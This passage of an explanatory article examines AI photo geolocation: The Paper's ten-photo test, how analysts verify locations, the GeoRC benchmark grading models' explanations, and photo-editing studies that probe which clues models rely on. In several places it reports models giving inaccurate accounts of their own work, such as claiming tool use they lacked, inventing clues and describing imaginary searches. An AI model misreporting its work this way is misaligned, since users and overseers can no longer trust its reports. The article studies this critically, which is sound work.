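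They still think humans are necessary, because no model came close to finding the exact spot every time. They stress that a wrong location can kill people in the military setting of Anthropic's study, and that Bellingcat's own reputation depends on precise facts.

The errors alone don't prove the point, since an analyst might have failed on many of the same 52 photos. A better argument is that an analyst can test a proposed place against other images and decline to publish it if it doesn't fit, but the models' output gives little help in deciding which answers to test. Postma told CJR in 2025 that using a model was like "staring into a black box", and that he used it to interpret details he might otherwise miss.

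### The Paper's ten photos

In November the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻) published a smaller test of the same claim in *AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026). In its paraphrase, the claim was that models had approached or even surpassed human level. Its fact-checkers took ten photos from colleagues' phones, each from a different country, removed the coordinates and gave them to six systems with the same prompt. Four were chatbots, namely the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese service Doubao, and DeepSeek with web search. The other two were GeoSeer and Geo-Sleuth, an open-source tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

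ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 km and Geo-Sleuth 0.63 km, and each placed six photos within 1 km and seven within 25 km. Gemini's median error was 259 km and DeepSeek's 420 km, and each placed five photos within 25 km. The paper compared these medians with the same GeoGuessr figures that Anthropic had used, and found that ChatGPT's and Geo-Sleuth's were far below the Champion Division's 151 km.

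That comparison has the same flaw as Anthropic's, and its much smaller sample makes the flaw worse. Gemini placed five of the ten photos within 25 km. If it had placed a sixth that close, its median would have dropped from 259 km to less than 25 km, and it too would have appeared to beat the champions. The Paper warns that ten photos and a single run give only a rough indication. ChatGPT could also search the web, unlike the players.

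GeoSeer came first and Doubao second on total GeoGuessr points. They pinpointed fewer photos than ChatGPT but scored higher because their errors were more even. ChatGPT's seven near-perfect answers were worth close to 35,000 of the 50,000 points, so its rank depended on how badly it missed the other three.

According to GeoSeer's website, the tool places 67% of the photos in Im2GPS3k within 1 km of their true location. That is far better than PIGEOTTO did, but the overlap between Im2GPS3k and public Flickr data may account for part of that result. On The Paper's private photos, far fewer of GeoSeer's answers fell within 1 km than within 25 km.

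The most useful finding was that an analyst's sense that a photo is easy is a poor guide to whether a model's answer is right. Before the test, the fact-checkers rated each photo's difficulty from 1 (easiest) to 10. They gave a 1 to a photo of a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles, with a clear bus-stop sign and a landmark building. It came only seventh in the systems' combined scores, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. The highest-scoring photo was one from Spain that the fact-checkers had rated 5. All six systems located it to within 1 km, and their combined score of 29,997 out of 30,000 implies an average error of about 140 metres.

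The systems also used different methods. For a photo of the Chilean coast, ChatGPT identified a jetty and then found a 2023 government decree that mentioned a jetty, promenade and boathouse at Porvenir Bay. Gemini started from the lens-shaped clouds, which form when moist wind crosses mountains. The Paper's fact-checkers use both methods. They find that searching works quickly when a photo shows something man-made, but can keep gathering evidence for a wrong first guess when it shows only landscape.

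### How an analyst confirms a place

The information researcher Mike Caulfield told CJR that a model's reasoning is most valuable when it offers "a place or a clue you can go verify". An analyst verifies a proposed place by matching fixed features in the photo against satellite and street-level images of it. This check doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer.

The analyst starts by listing features unlikely to have moved, such as buildings, road junctions, walls and hills, and their positions relative to one another. At Noordwijk, these would be a hotel on the shore, dunes beside it and the wheel beyond them. The analyst then looks for the same arrangement in overhead imagery. This step rules out Scheveningen because its wheel is on a pier. Noordwijk would remain a candidate if it had a hotel with the right outline in the right position relative to the dunes.

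The next step is to work out where the camera stood. If a lamp post in the photo lines up with a church tower behind it, the camera was somewhere on the line through both on the map. A second pair of aligned objects gives a second line, and the camera stood where the two lines cross. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #14*, includes matching camera angles among the exercises in a course for investigators.

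This can be very precise when some of the objects are close. If the lamp post is 50 metres away and the tower 500 metres, moving 5 metres to one side shifts the post against the tower by about five degrees, which is easy to see. With mountains 10 km and 20 km away, the photographer would have to move about 1.8 km to one side to produce the same shift. An analyst can therefore use a view of distant peaks to confirm the valley beyond doubt and still not know which side of it the camera was on.

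Finally, the analyst looks at street-level images from the calculated position and compares small details, such as the number of windows on each floor or the spacing of the poles. One difference that no change over time could explain is enough to reject the place. A match needs several features in the right arrangement, because any single feature may be common. Strick also warns against jumping to assumptions when two videos appear to match. An analyst who already has a candidate may look only for similarities.

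All this is much easier than finding the place from nothing, because the analyst has less ground to search. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. A circle with a radius of 25 km covers about 1,960 square kilometres, so a guess known to be within 25 km leaves about one part in 76,000 of that land to search. A guess known to be within 1 km leaves little more than three square kilometres, which a person can inspect street by street. But the analyst doesn't know in advance how far off the guess is, so if nothing nearby matches, the right place may be in the next valley or on another continent.

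Matching also requires reference images. Street View does not cover every country, and a satellite image may be too coarse to show a wall or a pole. Images of an open plain or a forest may be sharp but show nothing distinctive, which is why The Paper's fact-checkers gave their highest difficulty rating to a road near Lake Turkana in Kenya. *Online Masterclass in Visual Intelligence* (Macguire, 2026), a Bellingcat course description, lists blurred pictures, remote villages and short videos without landmarks among the cases where most investigations stall. Analysts would most like a model's help with these cases, but its answers to them are also the hardest to confirm.

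Places also change. Snow hides road markings, shelling destroys buildings, and a Ferris wheel may be there only for the summer. An analyst can often account for these changes by checking older satellite images, if they exist. The reference images may even be false. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that someone had hidden on Yandex Maps under copied squares of forest. The repeated patches looked odd, and images from other providers showed the buildings underneath. An analyst who had consulted only Yandex might have rejected the correct location.

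A model's statement that it has done the matching doesn't establish that it did. The Paper found that systems described using map tools they did not necessarily have full access to, and ChatGPT wrote after the test that it had never actually run the three-dimensional terrain comparison in Google Earth. That, too, is only the model's account, so a log of the tools it called would be better evidence.

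Geo-Sleuth is an example of a more open process. It collects candidate places from text in the image and reverse image search. It then compares the photo with satellite images and Google and Baidu street images, and uses the sun's direction, shadows and skyline. The language model examines only the best few candidates. The report gives coordinates, a margin of error, a confidence rating and the supporting images, which an analyst can inspect. Geo-Sleuth was no more accurate than ChatGPT on the ten photos. Its reliance on reference images may mislead it in landscapes that look alike, according to the paper.

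### Better than which humans?

"Superhuman" can mean faster than a person. The best models are clearly faster than an analyst who spends hours on a photo, as Postma and Ramalho found under some conditions and as Higgins implied with his whisk example. It's less clear that they are faster than a good GeoGuessr player, since o3 was often slower than Patterson in their match.

The claim that models are better than most people is also safe. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km, while Gold Division players, who practise the game, had a median of 1,714 km. They were tested on different pictures, but that is unlikely to explain a 46-fold gap.

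In Mao and colleagues' test, the better of two World Cup finalists' guesses outscored Claude Opus 4.8. Talreja and colleagues also judged champions slightly ahead of the models they had tested. Mythos may have overtaken champions since, but Anthropic's comparison can't show this because it didn't test Mythos and the champions on the same photos. Even if Mythos won a fair GeoGuessr match, it might not be better than champions at locating holiday snapshots.

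An analyst with tools and time has a different task from a GeoGuessr player, who has to guess but doesn't have to prove the answer. The analyst can search archives, ask a local person, return to the photo a day later, and report that the location remains unknown. Anthropic's test measured none of this, and Anthropic denied its models the tools an analyst would use. A fair experiment would give the same unpublished photos to analysts alone, models with tools, and analysts working with a model, then count the hours each group spent and the wrong places it declared confirmed.

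## GeoRC: champion players grade the models' explanations

An analyst who has no images to match a photo against must rely mostly on the model's reasons. Talreja and colleagues built GeoRC to measure how good those reasons are. Three top GeoGuessr players located 500 Street View scenes and explained their answers, and the researchers scored how closely the models' explanations agreed with the players'.

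### The players and their explanations

Joshua Diao and Tejas Santanam play in the game's Champion Division, and Radu Casapu won the 2025 world championship. All three were students at Georgia Tech and co-authored the paper. Szabolcs Debre, whom Casapu beat in the 2025 final, won the title in Berlin in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site 444.hu.

The scenes came from 100 five-round games on popular world maps. All three players explained the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves, which makes 800 explanations. They had written instructions to follow their actual train of thought, describe each feature well enough for a non-expert to find it, and state how far it narrows the search. For example, concrete roads together with poles that carry a single insulator point to the Philippines, while an arid climate rules out little. They were also encouraged to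 mention a clue's limits. Thai buildings, for instance, look much the same all over Thailand, so they don't help identify the region.

The players cited infrastructure most often, followed by vegetation and architecture. In an interview with Georgia Tech (2026), Casapu said he starts with roads and electricity poles because they often look the same throughout a country. He then uses plants, landscapes and buildings to find the region.

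### How the scoring works

Each explanation is a list of points. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, acts as the judge. It takes the points in the model's list one at a time, compares each with the expert's whole list, and gives it a score from 0 to 100 for how well the expert's list supports it. The average of these scores is the precision. The judge then works in the other direction, scoring each of the expert's points against the model's whole list, and that average is the recall. A model that lists many useless features will have low precision, and one that overlooks most of what the expert noticed will have low recall. The F1 score combines the two and lies closer to the lower one:

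F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The judge must give zero unless both lists use the same type of evidence. A remark about road markings can't match one about trees, and naming the same country earns no points.

James Hays, the Georgia Tech professor who started the project, discusses a real example in *Geolocation*. Gemini 3 and Diao both explained how they located a jungle road in Malaysia, Gemini in seven points and Diao in five.

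| Feature | Gemini 3 | Diao |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical vegetation, traffic on the left | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Black-and-yellow chevron sign | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Plants on the roadside bank | A fern found throughout Malaysia | Fan-shaped weeds common in and near Terengganu |
| Concrete drain beside the road | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Faded double white centre lines | Not mentioned | Mentioned |
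| Region suggested | Penang Island | Terengganu |

On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini's seven points scored 0.75, 0.80, 0.95, 0.75, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.75. The precision is their average, 0.786. The recall was 0.68, partly because Gemini missed the centre lines, which Diao considered exclusive to Malaysia within the region. The F1 score is 2 × 0.786 × 0.68 / (0.786 + 0.68), or 0.729.

That is a high score for two explanations that suggest opposite coasts of the Malay Peninsula. It reflects the rules for the human graders, which the researchers used to calibrate the automatic judge. Graders decide whether two explanations describe the same features, and ignore whether the claims about where those features occur are right. Under these rules, "white outer lines typical of Africa" counts as a match for "white outer lines typical of the Middle East". The scoring in this example was also generous. No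 point scored below 0.60, so the drain earned at least that much, although Diao never mentioned one.

### Accuracy beside explanation scores

The table gives the main results, with precision, recall and F1 out of 100.

| | Correct country | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casapu | 97.3% | | | |
| Diao | 96.7% | | | |
| Santanam | 90.0% | | | |
| Experts, scored against one another | | 55.1 | 65.4 | 56.7 |
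| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 49.6 | 44.1 | 43.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4% | 52.2 | 38.2 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 49.7 | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.0% | 48.2 | 44.3 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 46.2 | 47.6 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.4% | 24.0 | 48.3 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.4% | 26.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.0% | 23.6 | 35.6 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 58.4% | 22.3 | 36.9 | 24.0 |
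| Text model told the place but shown no image | | 27.9 | 20.1 | 18.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is more accurate than the third expert but less accurate than the other two. The experts' percentages correspond to 146, 145 and 135 correct answers out of 150, so they appear to cover only the scenes that all three explained. The models located all 500, which makes the comparison inexact. Casapu's six-point lead over Gemini is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be because the 150 scenes were easier than the full set.

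Counting correct countries also differs from scoring the game. In the deciding game of the 2026 final, Debre was shown a dirt road in the former Soviet Union and put his pin in the middle of Belarus, a country GeoGuessr does not cover. As 444.hu explains, he was hedging between Ukraine and the Baltic states, and his guess beat his opponent's. The same guess would be counted as wrong on GeoRC's measure.

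The gap is wider for explanations. GPT-4.1, the best model on this measure, scored 13 points below the level at which the experts agree with one another. It also named the right country much less often than the other large models, so a model that is better at locating a scene isn't necessarily better at explaining its answer. Gemini 3 Pro scored three points lower on explanations than its predecessor, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. Hays remarks in *Geolocation* that the gap does not seem to have narrowed much over the last few generations of models.

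The precision and recall scores suggest that what the large models mention overlaps fairly well with what a champion would mention, but that all of them except GPT-4.1 leave out much of what the champion noticed. Talreja and colleagues scored each pair of experts in only one direction. Swapping the two explanations would swap the experts' precision and recall, so about 60 is a fairer value for both. Gemini 3 Pro falls 8 points below that on precision and 22 on recall.

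### An explanation written without the photo

To test how much of the score requires looking at the photo, Talreja and colleagues had a language model write explanations from the country and city of each scene, without the image. These explanations scored 18.1, about a third of what experts score against one another. A writer who knows that a scene is in Malaysia can use general knowledge of the country to mention traffic on the left and coconut palms, and will often be right.

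Two further baselines show that the scale works at its extremes. A paraphrase of an expert's explanation scored 97.9, so the judge recognises the same clues in different words. An expert's explanation of a different, randomly chosen scene scored 1.9, so a well-written explanation of the wrong scene scores close to zero.

The four small open-weight models scored between 22.4 and 29.1, not far above the writer who never saw the photo, and all four had lower precision than that writer. Talreja and colleagues conclude that these models take very little from the image. That goes a bit too far, since the models must have taken something from the images to get most of the countries right. The comparison also puts them at a disadvantage, because the writer always knew the right place, while they named the wrong country for 31% to 42% of the scenes, and features typical of the wrong country will seldom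 match an expert's. The safer conclusion is that a reader learns little more about the photo from such an explanation than from a guidebook entry on the country. This applies only to small models, since the researchers lacked the hardware for the largest open-weight ones.

The large models do better, with GPT-4.1 scoring about two thirds of the way from the 18.1 baseline to the experts. But someone who has only the explanation can't tell which parts came from the photo. A plausible list of local features is weak evidence that the model looked for them, because a text model can write such a list without any picture.

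### The kinds of error

Talreja and colleagues sorted the models' errors into several types, which they illustrate with examples instead of counting them.

The first is tying a clue to the wrong country. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this when it took the Czech roadside post for a German one, as did GPT-5 when it placed a Swiss lane in France, partly because the lane had no centre line. *Geolocation* has a clearer case from South Africa. GPT-5 chose the countryside near Clare in South Australia, based on eucalyptus trees, wire fencing and wooden poles, and ruled out South Africa because of its vegetation. All three experts recognised the small insulators on the crossbar of those same poles as South African. As with the Czech post, checking that the clue was in the photo would not have exposed the mistake.

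The second type is invented clues. In the published version of the paper, Talreja and colleagues mention "phantom writing, imagined infrastructure, misidentified flora". In a scene from India, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a distant industrial site as a particular company's sugar plant in Nag Hammadi, Egypt, and called its blue roofs, smokestacks and communications tower a perfect match. Such detail makes an explanation more convincing, but it also makes this one easy to refute, because anyone can look up a picture of the real plant.

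Some explanations also cited tools the models did not have. Qwen3-VL's explanation for an Australian scene cited an examination of Google Earth and placed the scene in the Canterbury region of New Zealand, near Featherston on the North Island. This is contradictory because Canterbury is on the South Island. The Paper found in November 2026 that models later than those in GeoRC still produced such claims. When its fact-checkers asked about tools after the test, Gemini's heavily qualified answer was that it could analyse whatever satellite or street images it had access to, but could not freely operate a three-dimensional globe.

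The fourth type is a fact that is true almost anywhere. Llama 3.2's explanation listed a blue sky with white clouds as consistent with the climate of Victoria, Australia. This detail is accurate and harmless, but it makes the evidence look more extensive than it is.

Finally, models miss small details. The experts noticed yellow and black stripes on the ends of a bridge in Panama, and the black back of a distant road sign in Brazil. In Norway, one expert saw faint long dashes along the edge of the road, whereas Sweden uses short ones. Even the best models left these out and mostly cited large features of the picture. A reader can't tell from an explanation that a detail is missing unless someone has already found it in the photo.

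Talreja and colleagues suspect that the models lose such details when their software shrinks the image. To test this, they gave Gemma 3 two scenes at full size and again at 256 by 256 pixels, about a sixty-eighth of the original pixel count. Shrinking moved its guess for one scene from North Dakota to Kharkiv in Ukraine, and for the other from Vermont to the Cotswolds in England. The evidence that shrinking removed particular clues is mixed. Gemma cited a stop sign in the Vermont scene only at full size, but it cited the power lines in the North Dakota scene at both sizes, first as typical of North America and then as support for Ukraine.

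### What agreement with an expert can show

Experts agree only moderately, at 56.7, because no explanation lists everything and several sets of true clues can point to the same country. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the South African scene without mentioning the poles that all three experts relied on. The judge sees only text, so it can't distinguish a true clue the expert left out from an invented one, since neither appears in the expert's list. A precision of 50 therefore doesn't mean that half of an explanation is false.

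The experts could also see the game's compass, which the models lacked. It helps to determine the hemisphere from the position of the sun, and the experts sometimes used it with a map. In an Argentine scene, one expert compared the angles of the road and a ridge with the map and found that Provincial Route 1 in San Luis fitted well, which no model could have done from the picture alone. The compass helps the experts' accuracy, and it lowers a model's recall whenever an expert lists evidence that depends on it.

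The automatic judge is another source of error. Talreja and colleagues compared its scores with human ones on 225 pairs of explanations and found a correlation of 0.69, so the judge's scores account for a little under half of the variation in the human ones. The two differed by about 12 points on average, nearly as much as the gap between GPT-4.1 and the experts, which makes the score too rough to rely on for a single explanation. Many of these errors cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, and the judge's scores were neither too high nor too low overall, but they could still be too high for one kind of writer and too low for another. The 225 pairs also mixed experts' explanations with those of a model and of the writer who saw no image. Such different groups are easier to rank than one model's explanations, so the correlation within a single group is probably lower. No judge could match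 the graders perfectly, because the graders did not fully agree with one another (their F1 scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect).

To catch invented clues, the researchers also tried a judge that could see the photo. This was a much larger vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which marked each statement as true or false of the image. Agreement with the human graders fell to 0.50. Part of the drop may come from a change in method, since this version scored whole explanations at once instead of one point at a time. But the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to automate the simplest part of checking a model's reasoning, which is checking whether a clue is in the photo.

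High agreement would not show that an explanation is faithful either, since a model that had recognised the place could list the same clues. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models*, describe good GeoRC results as "reasoning faithfulness". But they built their system from experts' explanations, so it will sound more like an expert however it reaches its answers.

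### Newer models and the remaining champions

In July 2026 Casapu told Georgia Tech that perhaps only a handful of players could still beat some of the top models, and that soon there might be none. He thought a model could be a harder opponent than a person because even the best people make mistakes, while a well-trained model is consistent. GeoRC's figures don't show that advantage, since he and Diao both made fewer country errors than any model. Later evidence fits his forecast better, including Claude Opus 4.8's scores compared with those of the World Cup finalists and the improvement Postma and Ramalho found.

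These results concern the models' answers. GeoRC's newest model is Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so its scores don't show how well the models of late 2026 explain themselves. Newer models may miss fewer details. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solve many image problems that the best models of 2025 could not, though both remain weak at geometry. Better image understanding would help a model notice an insulator or a dashed line, but it would not by itself stop the model from adding clues to an answer it had already reached.

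### Hays's view that the place comes first

Hays believes the models mostly settle on an answer first and add the clues afterwards. In the Georgia Tech interview, he asked why invented features so often fit the correct answer. If a model reasoned from clues to a place, an imagined clue ought to lead it to the wrong place, since nothing in the photo ties that clue to the true location. Hays concludes that the model recognises Italy, say, for many reasons at once and is then "hunting for evidence to support that".

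The argument is good, but it applies only to the invented clues. It is hard to explain why a model would invent a clue that fits the right country unless something else had already pointed it there, and the explanations written without a photo show that a place name is enough to generate such clues. The same explanation may also contain true clues that did contribute to the answer.

Recognition and reading can also influence each other. In the Ukrainian village scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro read blurred lettering on a bus stop as the start of the name Zolotonosha and chose a village just south of that town. Like a person, a model that already suspects Ukraine is more likely to see a Ukrainian town's name in a smudge. It may then use that name to choose the village, even if it invented the clue. The model's explanation alone can't show whether that happened.

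A hill road in Uruguay, which *Geolocation* presents as very difficult, shows how hard it is to settle the question from examples. Casapu thought the electricity poles looked wooden, which would fit Uruguay. Gemini 2.5 Pro also answered Uruguay, but described weathered concrete poles of a design common in the Uruguayan countryside. GPT-5 answered Portugal and described slim concrete poles in a common Portuguese style. If Casapu was right about the wood, both models got the material wrong and then described the poles as typical of the country they had named. That looks like a search for evidence to support their answers. But both models may simply have misperceived the material and then made different mistakes about where such poles are found.

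Talreja and colleagues offer the order of the text as further evidence, since the models tend to state a conclusion and then justify it. But the prompt asked for the location first and the evidence second. The order is also an unreliable sign. Gemini's explanation of the Ukrainian scene narrowed from Eastern Europe to Ukraine to a single village, as an expert's might, but ended with an imaginary search.

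Mukherjee and Trivedi, who let models turn and move through Street View before guessing, report evidence that models stick with a mistaken first idea. In rounds that ended with the correct city, the models' guesses moved steadily closer to the true location, and the researchers interpret the contrast with failed rounds as a sign of confirmation bias. But sorting rounds by outcome makes some contrast inevitable, because a round can only end in the right city if the guesses get there. A model that couldn't work out where it was would also fail to converge, even without confirmation bias.

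Counting errors would be a fairer test of Hays's view. If invented clues play no part in the answer, answers explained with them should be wrong no more often than other answers about equally difficult scenes. A higher error rate would suggest that some invented clues lead to wrong answers, although a blurred or unusual photo could cause both the invention and the error. Researchers can avoid that problem by changing a clue in the photo and nothing else. *GeoCloak* (2026), a system that edits photos this way, treats a model's account of its clues as a generated narrative and does not assume that it reveals the model's hidden reasoning.

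## Editing clues in a photo to see what an answer depends on

If a clue helped to produce an answer, changing the clue should change the answer, or at least the model's confidence in it. The change should also be in the direction the explanation implies. Suppose a model places a road in Malaysia and cites the electricity poles. If a researcher swaps the poles for an Indonesian type, the guess should shift towards Indonesia. If the guess doesn't change and the model still describes Malaysian poles, its explanation is wrong for the edited photo, which is a reason to doubt the explanation it gave for the original.

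Weyand and colleagues ran a crude version of this test by sliding a grey box across PlaNet's photos. With AI image editors, researchers can now erase a sign or change its wording while leaving the rest of the street almost untouched. Several of the teams doing this wanted to stop strangers from locating people through their photos, so they designed their experiments to mislead models rather than check explanations.

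### GeoCloak's edits and their effects

Haoyang Xu and colleagues at the University of Hawaiʻi and Old Dominion University built *GeoCloak* to edit a photo before its owner posts it. First, o3 lists the clues in the photo and gives each a relevance score from 0 to 1. GeoCloak then selects the clue with the highest value of

0.8 · (1 − share of the picture the clue covers) + 0.2 · relevance

Next, o3 writes three instructions: remove the clue, replace it with a misleading one, or add a plausible new clue. One program marks the region to change and an image generator repaints it. o3 then guesses the location of the original and all three edited versions. GeoCloak keeps the version whose guess is furthest from the original guess, without using the true location.

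In one example, o3 placed a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio, and explained its guess mainly by a cluster of Tiffany & Co. and Gucci storefronts. When the researchers removed the Tiffany storefront, o3 still guessed Columbus but cited other details. When they added a plaque reading "PLAZA MARIE JOSE MARTI", it guessed Coral Gables, Florida. The plaque edit shows that o3 responds to a written name, but not how it arrived at Columbus, since the original photo had no plaque.

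The main test used 172 photos in the style of social media posts. The table gives the percentage that each model placed in the right country and city. For comparison, it includes results with random noise added to every pixel.

| Model | Country, original | Country, noise | Country, edited | City, original | City, noise | City, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 99.4 | 83.4 | 32.2 | 30.6 | 9.5 |
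| o3 | 97.7 | 97.1 | 72.2 | 28.6 | 32.6 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 97.1 | 65.7 | 44.6 | 39.2 | 11.8 |

Noise made little difference. With 172 photos, a city score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so o3's apparent improvement with noise could easily be chance. The edits cut city accuracy by about two thirds or more, although they changed only one part of each picture. The country scores need some caution. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection the photos come from as limited to California, so a model that always answered "United States" would score close to 100% on the originals.

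The second test used 600 street scenes from 60 cities worldwide, which Huang and colleagues had collected. Editing lowered o3's country accuracy from 74.1% to 34.4% and its city accuracy from 58.0% to 24.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's country accuracy fell from 86.7% to 44.4%, and its city accuracy fell from 67.3% to 26.4%. Xu's team did not report results for GPT-5 on these scenes.

A comparison of different treatments of the same region in the first set of photos is more informative about how o3 uses clues.

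| Treatment of the selected region | Country | City |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 28.6% |
| White patch | 95.5% | 25.4% |
| Blur | 93.2% | 24.0% |
| Clue removed | 95.6% | 22.1% |
| Clue replaced | 75.9% | 15.4% |
| New clue added | 71.4% | 13.2% |
| Whichever edit moved o3's guess furthest | 72.2% | 9.4% |

Supplying a false clue affected the answer much more than hiding or removing the real one, which had little effect. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-5-mini on 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world. Removing clues lowered the share of guesses within 25 km of the true location from 48.4% to 44.0%. Their system, GeoShift, lowered it to 9.1% by picking a false location with similar climate and terrain and changing about three details per photo to match it.

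Removal mattered more for exact positions. It cut the share of guesses within 1 km from 17.0% to 10.9%, a drop of more than a third, compared with less than a tenth at 25 km. That fits the view of Shi and colleagues that landscape and climate narrow a photo down to a region, while small details such as signs identify the spot. Their first evidence was weaker because it came from counting which clues the model mentioned in its reasoning traces.

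### Why these edits do not measure faithfulness

GeoCloak's selection rule is suitable for a defence, but it biases an experiment. Suppose the edits had no meaningful effect, and each one changed o3's guess on a random 10% of photos just because something in the photo was different. At least one of three edits would then change the guess on about 27% of photos (1 − 0.9³), and GeoCloak would keep that edit. The results for GPT-5 and Gemini don't have this particular flaw, because the researchers never used those models to choose edits, but the edits still came from a process that selected for large effects.

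GeoCloak's rule for choosing a clue is also a poor test of the explanation, because it gives small size four times as much weight as relevance. A storefront that covers 30% of the picture and has the maximum relevance, 1, scores 0.76. A sticker that covers 1% and has a relevance of 0.2 scores 0.83, so GeoCloak edits the sticker. Editing the top-ranked clue reduced o3's city accuracy to 9.4%, compared with 16.3% for a random clue and 20.6% for the lowest-ranked one. This shows that the ranking helps the defence, but not that o3 relies on the clues it rates most relevant.

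GeoCloak's protected photos look fairly natural. Twenty volunteers judged 85.4% of them natural, compared with 98.1% of the originals and 30.6% of the noisy versions. Protecting a photo takes three repaintings of about 25 seconds each on a data-centre chip. It also takes five or six queries to o3, so the owner has to send the unprotected photo to OpenAI. The protected photo also contains a false detail, which its owner may mind more than a blurred sign.

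Yixin Wu and colleagues built a separate system, also called *GeoCloak*, that edits a photo for up to 20 rounds, stopping early if its own model predicts the wrong country. It reduced average city accuracy from 41.2% to 9.9% across 11 combinations of model and method. Wu's team points out that a wrong country prediction doesn't mean every revealing clue is gone.

### Why an unchanged answer proves little

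A model can use a clue and still give the same answer without it, because the other clues are enough. Take a made-up model that must choose between Malaysia and Indonesia and starts with no preference. It sees a sign in English and Arabic that is 20 times as likely in Malaysia, a type of pole that is 5 times as likely there, and a roadside drain that is twice as likely. If the clues are independent, the odds multiply, so their logarithms add:

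ln 20 + ln 5 + ln 2 = 3.00 + 1.61 + 0.69 = 5.30

That is odds of 200 to 1, or a 99.5% probability of Malaysia. Editing the photo has the following effects.

| Edit | Log-odds for Malaysia | Probability of Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.30 | 99.5% |
| Drain removed | 4.61 | 99.0% |
| Poles removed | 3.69 | 97.6% |
| Sign removed | 2.30 | 90.9% |
| Sign and poles removed | 0.69 | 66.7% |
| Sign replaced with one 50 times as likely in Indonesia | −1.61 | 16.7% |

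The model uses all three clues, and the sign is the strongest. Yet it still answers Malaysia when any one or two of them are removed, and only the false sign changes its answer. Removing a clue takes away its support for Malaysia, while replacing it can also add support for Indonesia. This may be why removing clues had so little effect in both sets of experiments, and why the guess stayed at Columbus when the Tiffany storefront was removed.

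A researcher who recorded the probabilities would see the sign's contribution, because removing it lowers the log-odds by 3.00. Real networks don't necessarily combine evidence by simple addition. If either of two signs is enough to support the answer, erasing one may change neither the answer nor its probability.

Removing a clue that the explanation cites should change the explanation, even if the answer rightly stays the same. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. If an editor removes the headlights, "car" is still the right answer, but an explanation that still cites headlights has failed.

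### False place names on signs

*SIGNPOST-BENCH* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment on one kind of clue, the writing in a scene. It used five versions of each of 5,111 scenes: the original, one in which an image editor had erased up to three pieces of text, and three with new text in the same positions. The new text suited the area in one version, was unrelated in another, and was a real place name from another continent in the third. Twenty models then gave coordinates for every version.

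The median error rose from 282 km on the originals to 1,347 km on the scenes with false place names. The scenes with the text erased are a fairer baseline than the originals, since they also went through the image editor. Compared with them, suitable text reduced the average error by 379 km, while unrelated text increased it by 959 km and false place names by 1,577 km. Damage from repainting can't explain these results, because the scenes with suitable text were also repainted and the models did better on them. All 20 models also did worse with the text erased than on the originals. These comparisons are good evidence that the models use signs.

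The unrelated text is a less neutral control than it sounds, because the instructions asked for text in a different language or script. A shop sign in Thai is a clue to Thailand even if it names no place. This probably explains much of the 959 km.

Li and colleagues tested whether models followed the false names, using the 1,732 scenes whose false text a map service could locate. The share of guesses within 50 km of the false place ranged from 6.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 20.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, with GPT-5 at 11.6%. Every model's guesses moved closer to the false place on average, by 343 to 1,926 km depending on the model, but only 44.5% to 60.6% of each model's guesses moved closer at all. The averages therefore come largely from scenes in which a model's guess moved most of the way to the false place.

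The main experiment asked only for coordinates, so its results show what the models respond to but include no explanations to check. In a follow-up, two models had to describe the scene and the text separately, then judge whether the text matched the scene. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected the conflict in 14.2% of the scenes with false names, and GPT-4o-mini in 32.8%. A prompt designed to warn them about such conflicts raised Gemini's figure to 49.0% but lowered GPT-4o-mini's to 19.3%. An overseer therefore can't rely on a model to report that a sign contradicts the rest of the scene.

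### Landmarks that outweigh other clues

Las Vegas has a copy of the Eiffel Tower, and a model given a photo of it may answer Paris despite the surroundings. *HoloGeo* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this landmark bias and measures it with three versions of a photo: the whole picture, the picture with the landmark masked, and the landmark alone. The model's answer to the landmark alone is the place the landmark suggests, in this case Paris.

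The first measure, bias intensity, is how much the log-probability of Paris rises when the landmark is visible. The second, bias harmfulness, is how much the log-odds of the true place against Paris fall. For a photo taken in Las Vegas, for example, a model might give Paris 10% and Las Vegas 60% with the tower masked, but Paris 70% and Las Vegas 20% with it visible.

Intensity = ln 0.70 − ln 0.10 = 1.95

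Harmfulness = ln(0.60 / 0.10) − ln(0.20 / 0.70) = 1.79 + 1.25 = 3.04

A landmark can have high intensity without misleading the model. The real Eiffel Tower also raises the probability of Paris, but in that case Paris is the correct answer. These measures also detect influences too weak to change the answer, which a count of changed answers would miss. However, they require the model's probabilities, so they can't be calculated for models whose providers return only text, as Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *GEOCONTEXT*.

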